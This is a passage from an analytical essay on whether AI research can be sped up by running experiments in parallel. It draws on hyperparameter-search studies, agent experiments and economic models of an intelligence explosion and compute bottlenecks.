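With one GPU, the agent makes an edit, waits for the result and then chooses the next edit. When it had 16 GPUs, it ran experiments in waves of 10 to 13. A wave could be a small grid, such as every combination of three weight decays and four learning rates. Grids waste trials when most of the hyperparameters don't matter, but an agent can use earlier results to pick the two that seem worth combining. It can then test directly whether the best learning rate depends on the weight decay.

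About 910 experiments at that wave size would take 70 to 91 waves, and eight hours allows about 80 waves of six minutes each. The serial depth was therefore at most around 80 or 90, which is roughly a tenth of the depth of a fully sequential search but five times the 16 rounds in the 2020 optimization contest.

| Experiments | What the agent mainly tried | Best score at the end |
|---|---|---|
| First 200 | Common hyperparameters | 0.981 |
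| 200–420 | Model width | 0.977 |
| 420–560 | Tuning the wider model | 0.975 |
| 560–700 | Optimizer settings | 0.974 |
| 700–910 | Combinations of settings | Almost no change |

SkyPilot calls the wider model the biggest single jump and says parallel search made it possible. The agent tested six widths in one wave and could see the trend at once. SkyPilot suggests that a sequential agent might have tried one slightly wider model, seen no gain and moved on, but SkyPilot didn't test this. The width phase improved the score by 0.004, while the ordinary sweeps in the first phase improved it by 0.022, about three quarters of the total improvement.

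The first phase took perhaps 15 to 20 waves, and many of its experiments could probably have run in fewer waves, since they tested separate settings against the same starting code. The later phases had a clearer order, because the agent couldn't tune the wider model until it had chosen a width.

Three of the 16 GPUs were a faster type, on which the same code scored about 0.005 lower, a bigger difference than the whole improvement after experiment 420. The agent noticed this and began screening ideas on the slower GPUs, then retesting the best two or three on the faster ones. If the starting score came from a slower GPU and the final one from a faster one, the hardware accounts for about a sixth of the reported improvement.

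Faster thinking would have saved little time in either arrangement, because setup and thinking take only about one minute of each six-minute cycle. That share is smaller when experiments are longer. In *Athanor* (2026), agents working on the later stages of language-model training were active for about 9% of their hours and spent the rest waiting on jobs.

### Parallel and sequential agents on equal budgets

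Testing SkyPilot's assumption requires holding the number of experiments fixed. *Auto Research with Specialist Agents Develops Effective and Non-Trivial Training Recipes* (2026) compares speed over the first 200 trials. One agent completed 2.26 trials an hour, and ten specialized agents that shared their results completed 18.15, or 80% of a perfect tenfold speedup. At those rates, 200 trials take 88 hours with one agent and 11 hours with ten. The rates alone don't show whether the ten agents' trials were as useful as the single agent's.

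Chen and colleagues compared the quality of the results from Sequential Search and Beam Search. Sequential Search keeps one program and tests one edit at a time. Beam Search keeps up to four programs and tests two edits of each before choosing which to keep, so a round has up to eight experiments. With 100 experiments and eight GPUs, Beam Search would need about 13 rounds, compared with 100 for Sequential Search.

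Sequential Search beat Beam Search on at least seven of the nine goals with each model, Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. For example, the Opus 5 agent cut the training time needed to reach the required score from 600 seconds to 210 with Sequential Search and to 270 with Beam Search. But in smaller tests of 30 experiments, each method won three of six comparisons. The advantage of working one step at a time may appear only after more experiments, or the small tests may have been too noisy to show it.

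Parallel runs did better in *Fork-and-Flush* (Cai, Ziakas and colleagues, 2026), which covers 13 long research and engineering problems such as packing shapes and speeding up code. Every method had the same budget of language-model use. One method used it all on a single long run, and another split it among four independent runs and kept the best result. Cai and colleagues' own method starts four runs, continues the best one alone for a while, then splits it into four again. Each new branch keeps the files but starts with an empty chat history.

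The scores in the table run from 0 to 1. The last column, calculated from the schedules, shows how much of the budget lies on the longest chain of successive work.

| Method | Average score | Longest chain |
|---|---|---|
| One long run | 0.47 | 100% |
| Best of four shorter runs | 0.54 | 25% |
| Fork-and-flush | 0.78 | About 46% |

Four short runs scored slightly higher on average and could finish in about a quarter of the time. Cai and colleagues found that an agent tends to settle on one approach early and spend the rest of its run refining it. On one problem, eight independent runs ended with scores between 68 and 100, and large gaps remained even after much more work. Starting several separate runs makes it less likely that the whole budget goes to a poor idea.

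Alternating between parallel and successive work produced the larger gain, though not all of it came from parallelism. On 11 of the problems, the long run scored 0.45, splitting without clearing the chat history scored 0.57, clearing without splitting scored 0.55, and doing both (fork-and-flush) scored 0.71. On the one problem that involved designing a neural network, fork-and-flush averaged 0.572, too close to the 0.560 from four separate runs to tell the two methods apart.

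Research in other settings also gives mixed results. *From Search to Research* (2026) found that parallel search beat sequential search with the same number of iterations on 50 financial research tasks. In *An Empirical Study of Multi-Agent Collaboration for Automated Research* (2026), agents that explored in parallel and then merged their results were best suited to broad, shallow searches under tight time limits. *AutoScientists* (2026) uses a team of nine agents but says that nine isn't the best number for every task.

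None of these comparisons varies only the number of experiments run at once. Beam Search tests several edits at once but also keeps several programs, and each of the four runs in Cai and colleagues' test was a long sequence of experiments. A direct test would give the same agent the same total number of five-minute experiments on Karpathy's task, split into rounds of 1, 4, 16 or 64, and repeat each search enough times to measure how much results vary by chance.

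## What the cases imply for parallel AI labor

Replacing successive rounds with parallel trials took less than twice as many trials in some of these cases and 121 times as many in another. For several others, nobody has measured the increase.

| Case | Rounds | Trials at once | When the search adapts | Parallel trials needed to replace the rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert tuning of deep belief networks | Several | Small grids, 41 trials in all | Between grids | About 3 times as many nearly matched it |
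| SMAC and TPE on 117 datasets | One per trial | 1 | Between trials | Less than 2 times as many |
| TPE in the 2020 contest | 16 | 8 | Between rounds | 3.7 times as many |
| TuRBO in the 2020 contest | 16 | 8 | Between rounds | 21.5 times as many |
| HEBO in the 2020 contest | 16 | 8 | Between rounds | 121 times as many |
| ASHA, fixed network structure | No fixed rounds | 25 | During training | Not measured |
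| PBT on four Atari games | Regular copying steps | 40 | During training | Probably more than 2 times as many |
| Agent testing one edit at a time | 100 | 1 | Between trials | Not measured, but 100 trials in about 13 rounds usually did worse |
| SkyPilot's agent with 16 GPUs | 70–91 | 10–13 | Between waves | Not measured |

All the measured cases involve adaptive selection in a search space that people had already defined. Matching a better adaptive method takes more parallel trials. ASHA and PBT adapt while models train, so replacing them with extra parallel trials would save little or no waiting.

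### From extra trials to exponents

Growth models of research assume that multiplying the number of researchers by k multiplies the speed of progress by k^λ, where λ is called the parallelization exponent. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) starts from one such model, by the economist Charles Jones. Doubling the speed of progress takes twice as many researchers if λ is 1, four times as many if it is 0.5, and about ten times as many if it is 0.3.

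Hyperparameter search gives a similar exponent if each machine counts as a worker. HEBO used 8 workers for 16 rounds, and random search would need 15,512 workers to match it in one round. That is 1,939 times as many workers for 16 times the speed, so the exponent λ is ln(16) / ln(1,939), or about 0.37. The exponents below are illustrative calculations and don't appear in the studies.

| Change | Workers multiplied by | Speed multiplied by | λ |
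|---|---|---|---|
| SMAC or TPE in 2016, 200 rounds to 1 | Less than 400 | 200 | At least 0.88 |
| BOHB, 1 worker to 32 | 32 | 15 | 0.78 |
| ASHA, 1 worker to 25 | 25 | 10 | 0.72 |
| TPE in 2020, 16 rounds to 1 | 60 | 16 | 0.68 |
| TuRBO in 2020, 16 rounds to 1 | 345 | 16 | 0.47 |
| HEBO in 2020, 16 rounds to 1 | 1,939 | 16 | 0.37 |

The 2016 row assumes 200 trials of equal length. The ASHA and BOHB rows each compare one method across different numbers of workers. In the other rows, random search replaces an adaptive method.

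A small difference in the exponent can mean a large difference in compute. If replacing R rounds takes m times as many trials, the exponent is λ = ln(R) / ln(R × m). For 16 rounds, an exponent of 0.4 means 64 times as many trials, and 0.3 means about 645 times.

### Why these exponents don't describe research as a whole

The exponent varies even within a single problem. One worker needs 20 rounds to find a threshold among a million values. The table compares larger numbers of workers with that baseline.

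| Workers | Rounds | Speedup | λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 10 | 2 | 0.63 |
| 9 | 6 | 3.3 | 0.55 |
| 99 | 3 | 6.7 | 0.41 |
| 999 | 2 | 10 | 0.33 |
| 999,999 | 1 | 20 | 0.22 |

Someone who measured the exponent with three workers and applied it to 999,999 would predict a speedup of about 6,100 instead of 20. Research speedups could be overestimated in the same way. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) suggests that a fast-growing population of AI researchers might start with the tasks that are easiest to divide, so each further task would be harder to divide than the last.

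The contest exponents also describe an extreme change, from 16 rounds to one. If HEBO could reach the same score in four rounds of 48 trials, which nobody has tested, it would need six times as many workers for four times the speed, an exponent of 0.77. Most of the extra compute would then come from going from four rounds to one.

Also, the workers in these calculations are machines that run trials, whereas those in the growth models are researchers who decide what to run.

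### Machines and researchers

A laboratory with 15,512 machines could replace HEBO's 16 rounds with a single random round. With only 8 machines, the random trials would take 1,939 hours, or about 81 days, compared with 16 hours for HEBO, even if the laboratory had 15,512 AI researchers.

Elapsed time is R × (t + h), where R is the number of rounds, t is the time per trial, and h is the thinking time per round. More machines can reduce R by running more trials in each round. More or better researchers can reduce h by deciding faster, R by choosing more informative trials, and t by designing shorter tests.

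Extra researchers can't make a hundred times as many runs possible, but a better way of choosing trials can make that many runs unnecessary, as HEBO's did. However, HEBO's advantage came from its method, not from more workers. Extra copies of HEBO would have learned from the same scores and interpreted them in the same way.

Researchers can also save compute by using prior knowledge to narrow the search space, or by using tests that need less compute to drop weak configurations early. But the laboratory still has to run the remaining trials, and once its choices of what to test are good, each additional researcher has less to improve.

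AI researchers also use compute, which leaves less for experiments unless the laboratory buys more. The scenario Greenblatt and Lifland describe, discussed below, assumes that a fifth of a company's compute goes to running its AI researchers.

Tests with teams of agents suggest that extra labor helps most when experimental capacity grows with it. In *ENPIRE* (2026), each additional coding agent came with its own robot, so a larger team could test more ideas at once. The agents copied each other's successful training methods, and larger teams took much less time to find a method that worked reliably. *AutoScientists* recommends using only enough agents to keep the available compute busy. On one of its tasks, the two smallest teams did better than the standard team of nine, and the largest team was never the best.

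Extra agents also need to do something the others aren't already doing. In *Scaling Discovery Requires Forgetting* (2026), four parallel agents did better than one on three of four tasks, by 21% on one of them, but gained nothing on nanochat-autoresearch, a language-model training task like Karpathy's. In *AReaL-RSI* (2026), agents that shared results and had specialized roles wrote GPU programs with 1.9–27.5% lower latency than agents that worked independently.

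Current agents can also be bad at managing parallel experiments. In *ResearchGym* (2026), agents that could launch several training runs at once spent their time fixing coordination problems and did worse than agents that ran experiments one after another. This may reflect the agents' skills in early 2026 more than parallel research in general.

### How much faster thinking can save

Suppose people take two days to interpret the results of a round and design the next one, and AI researchers who think 30 times as fast take 1.6 hours. With these invented figures, the speedup depends almost entirely on how long each experiment runs.

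| Time per experiment | One round at human speed | One round with thinking 30 times as fast | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 49 hours | 2.6 hours | 19 times |
| 1 day | 3 days | 1.07 days | 2.8 times |
| 1 week | 9 days | 7.07 days | 1.3 times |
| 90 days | 92 days | 90.07 days | 1.02 times |

The longest training runs are already in the bottom row. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) reports that training runs can take three months or more. A laboratory can fit only about four such runs into a year if each depends on the one before.

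But while a one-day experiment runs, faster researchers can do as much thinking as a person does in a month. The table leaves out any benefit from using that time to choose better experiments, or to find out what a long experiment would show by running a shorter one.

### The argument from slow corporations

In *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, Greenblatt and Lifland argue that this extra thinking would be very valuable. They compare three imaginary companies with the same total compute, equal to 10 million H100s (Nvidia's AI chips) running for a year.

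| Company | Researchers and engineers | Time they have to work | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| SlowCorp | 800 | 1 week | Nobody above the median at a leading AI company |
| NormalCorp | 4,000 | 1 year | The usual mix |
| AutomatedCorp | 200,000 | 50 years | All world-class |

AutomatedCorp's staff think 50 times as fast as people, so they can do 50 years' worth of thinking in one calendar year.

Most people would expect SlowCorp to waste much of its compute. Greenblatt and Lifland guess that NormalCorp would need at most a tenth of its year to match SlowCorp's total progress. The step from NormalCorp to AutomatedCorp is at least as large, so they argue that it should also speed up progress at least tenfold, and their best guess is about 20 times. Anyone who expects a small speedup has to explain why adding labor would matter so much less than removing it.

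The comparison of SlowCorp, NormalCorp and AutomatedCorp already allows for steeply diminishing returns to more workers. It treats the 50-fold increase in staff from NormalCorp to AutomatedCorp as worth no more than the fivefold increase from SlowCorp to NormalCorp. This is equivalent to raising the fivefold increase to the power of 0.7 and the 50-fold increase to the power of 0.3, both of which give a little over 3.

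Even at a constant exponent of 0.4, having 50 times as many workers would be equivalent to only about a 4.8-fold increase in speed. This exponent doesn't reduce the gain from thinking 50 times faster, because a researcher who thinks faster doesn't have to divide the work with anyone. Most of the increase in AutomatedCorp's labor therefore comes from faster thinking rather than more workers.

Greenblatt and Lifland consider several reasons why gaining labor might help less than losing it hurts. For example, a farm with enough water would lose most of its wheat if the water supply fell a hundredfold, but would gain little if it rose a hundredfold. They doubt that AI research is at a point where more labor would help so little, because the field has kept progressing while its compute has grown more than ten-million-fold since 2012. Researchers who thought 50 times more slowly than people could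 also argue, wrongly, that working at human speed would help them little.

Hyperparameter search supports the claim that losing the time to think between experiments does a lot of harm. SlowCorp would have to use a year's worth of compute in a week, with little chance to learn from the results. In the 2020 contest, random search, which chose its trials without using earlier results, finished far behind HEBO.

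The contest gives less support to the claim about AutomatedCorp, which has 50 times as long to think but no more calendar time for experiments. Only 52 successive one-week experiments fit in a year, however fast the researchers think. Greenblatt and Lifland recognize this difference and ask readers to ignore any advantage that AutomatedCorp would have from running computations for longer.

The speedup therefore depends on whether more thinking can shorten experiments or reduce the number of rounds. Greenblatt and Lifland expect experiments to need much less compute by then. For example, 100 H100s might be able to train a model about as capable as GPT-4 in a week.

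### Limits on how many researchers can work at once

Trammell objects to extending any fixed exponent to an unlimited number of researchers. Even an exponent of 0.3 would imply that 10 billion times as many researchers would make progress a thousand times as fast. In his example of a robot factory, no number of today's engineers could double productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to find possible improvements, put them in place and test them, probably over several rounds.

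He proposes that progress also depends on parallelization technology, the tools and methods that let researchers divide their work and combine the results. Whichever is scarcer, research effort or this technology, limits progress. For instance, if current tools let 10,000 researchers work together usefully, another million would add almost nothing until the tools improved.

A simulator of a factory's production line would let engineers test many changes at once without stopping the real line. ASHA similarly helps hyperparameter search run in parallel by giving work to machines that would otherwise wait for slow trials.

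Trammell describes three possible outcomes after AI automates research. If parallelization technology improves at least as fast as the supply of research effort, the limits of parallelization don't hold progress back. If it improves more slowly than research effort but faster than technology in general, growth still accelerates without limit, but the acceleration comes later. If it improves only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate but won't make it keep rising.

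Trammell does not claim that the limit will prevent an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems that improve AI dramatically accelerate progress. AI researchers may be much easier to coordinate than people because they can start with the same knowledge and share their code and results immediately. But copies of the same model tend to have the same biases. He suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr.

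Chan and colleagues think an intelligence explosion is possible. One of their main pieces of evidence is Ho and Whitfill's estimates of r, which measures how strongly AI progress responds to research effort after allowing for ideas getting harder to find. If r is above 1, progress accelerates after full automation unless something else limits it. Ho and Whitfill's central estimates for three areas of AI research are between 1.2 and 1.9. Chan and colleagues calculate that if r stayed in that range and nothing else slowed research, progress would be ten times as fast within about a year and a half.

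Ho and Whitfill themselves warn that this kind of model puts no limit on how much research can happen in parallel, so it would predict almost instant progress from a large enough group of researchers, even though some experiments must wait for the results of others. Chan and colleagues also say there is no direct evidence on how much long training runs and other slow processes would limit progress.

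### Compute as the limiting input

Even perfectly coordinated researchers would need compute for their experiments. Tom Davidson discusses this limit in *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* He uses a standard formula from economics,

speed = (½L^ρ + ½K^ρ)^(1/ρ).

L is the amount of cognitive labor and K is the amount of compute, each set to 1 today. When ρ is negative, labor can't fully replace compute, so if compute stays fixed, progress can't exceed 2^(−1/ρ) times today's speed, no matter how much labor the laboratory adds. The table also applies the formula to 900 times as much labor, the increase that Forethought asked AI researchers to imagine.

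| ρ | Speed with 900 times the labor | Maximum speed with unlimited labor |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 2 times today's | 2 times today's |
| −0.4 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| −0.2 | 10 | 32 |
| −0.1 | 17 | 1,024 |
| 0 | 30 | No limit |

Estimates from other parts of the economy range from −1.2 to −0.15. Davidson thinks a value between −0.2 and 0 is more likely for AI research. Economic studies usually cover cases where the ratio of labor to capital changes by about a factor of two, not a thousand. They also measure the effect of having more workers, not smarter or faster ones. Companies can also reorganize over time to make better use of an abundant input, and AI researchers might do this within days or weeks.

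Davidson's strongest argument is that research needs experiments rather than compute. If algorithms become twice as efficient, the same machines can run twice as many experiments on models of a given capability. A skeptic could reply that only experiments close to the size of the largest models matter. He answers that training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI compute over the past decade, so the number of such experiments must have fallen. If they were essential, progress in algorithms should have slowed.

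Chan and colleagues cite data suggesting that AI can't cause an intelligence explosion through software alone if experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs, but they say it is unclear whether experiments have to grow this way. Hyperparameter tuning gives mixed evidence. Small models can often predict the best learning rate for wider models, but they predict it less well for deeper models and longer training.

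A commenter on Davidson's post criticizes the formula itself by imagining a company with today's compute but only one employee, Bob, who thinks ten times more slowly than normal. If Bob's company is the starting point, a formula with a ρ of about −0.4 implies that even billions of superintelligent workers could make progress only a few times as fast. Today's companies are clearly far more than a few times as fast as Bob. The formula can therefore give sensible results only if it starts from the right balance between labor and compute, which nobody has measured.

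Davidson gives a 10–40% chance that software progress alone could increase effective training compute 100,000-fold in less than a year, despite compute limits, though he calls these numbers very tentative. Effective compute counts better algorithms as if they were extra hardware.

More detailed models also reach different conclusions depending on their assumptions. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) finds that bottlenecks don't prevent explosive growth if AI takes over the remaining tasks fast enough. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a one-point gain on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined measure of AI performance, would have to raise research productivity by at least 15% for progress to keep accelerating by itself. They roughly estimate the current effect at 9%, but think it is increasing.

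### What AI researchers expected

The researchers whom Forethought interviewed disagreed widely about how much progress abundant labor could make with limited compute. For a scenario with 900 times as much labor, but with compute growing at its usual rate, Forethought's overall range was 2 to 20 times the normal pace of progress.

| Researcher | Overall speedup | From better-designed experiments | From using smaller experiments where possible |
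|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5–3 times | 15% | 5% |
| 2 | 3.3 times | Some, but less than from fixing all bugs | More than from fixing all bugs (1.5–2 times) |
| 3 | 20 times | 2–4 times | 10 times |
| 4 | 2.5–10 times | 2–5 times | Very large |
| 5 | 3–10 times | 10–15% | 15–20% |

The overall speedups are calculated from the researchers' estimates of how long several years of normal progress would take. The estimates for better-designed and smaller experiments apply only to the experimental part of a project.

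One researcher thought that choosing experiments almost perfectly wouldn't be much better than what competent researchers already do, partly because noisy results limit how well anyone can choose. Another suggested that a few experiments produce most of the value, and that choosing better ones could therefore help a lot. Researchers also disagreed about small experiments. For example, training on human feedback works with GPT-3 but might not have improved GPT-2, so a laboratory that tested it only on the smaller model could have wrongly rejected it.

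A speedup of 2 to 20 times from a 900-fold increase in labor corresponds to an exponent of about 0.10 to 0.44. Most of the exponents from hyperparameter search are higher, but those searches added machines along with workers. The interviews are also weak evidence, since they included only five people and took place in March 2024, before agents could run long series of experiments.

### How well the analogy holds

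Hyperparameter search may make parallel research look easier than it is. A program can generate 15,512 random configurations in a moment because the search space already exists. Researchers can't list 15,512 useful ideas that way, because many good ideas occur to people only after they see an earlier result. Someone also had to create the search space, often through years of successive experiments, and the number of rounds doesn't include those experiments.

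A clear score also helps parallel search. The best of thousands of random trials is the one with the lowest error, so nobody has to understand the others. Thousands of research results with no single score could take a long time to interpret, and some would be misleading. AIs could do much of the interpretation, but they would first have to agree on what counts as success.

In other ways, hyperparameter search may make parallel research look harder than it is. The contest compares adaptive methods with random draws, which use no knowledge of the problem. A researcher who knows that the settings affect results independently, as in Feurer and Hutter's example, can test each one separately in the same round and combine the best values. More knowledge can therefore let a laboratory use fewer rounds without a huge increase in compute.

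Theory can sometimes entirely replace rounds of experiments. μP, for example, came from calculations of how signals grow as a network gets wider, and it can let developers avoid a hyperparameter search on the full-size model. But without later experiments, researchers might still rely on an incomplete explanation of why it works.

Researchers can also change the search space. The agents shrank Karpathy's model by using the same layer several times, which TPE couldn't have done with any number of parallel trials because it wasn't among its options. An agent doesn't need an earlier round if it can think of such a change from general knowledge, but it has to wait for the experiment if it needs a surprising result first.

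In his full paper, Trammell suggests studying past improvements to a small language model to see how much they depended on one another. Researchers could probably have discovered independent improvements at the same time, but improvements that work only in combination may have required successive steps. SkyPilot's experiment seems to include both kinds, since the agent mostly tested separate settings in its early sweeps but had to choose the model's width before it could tune the wider model.
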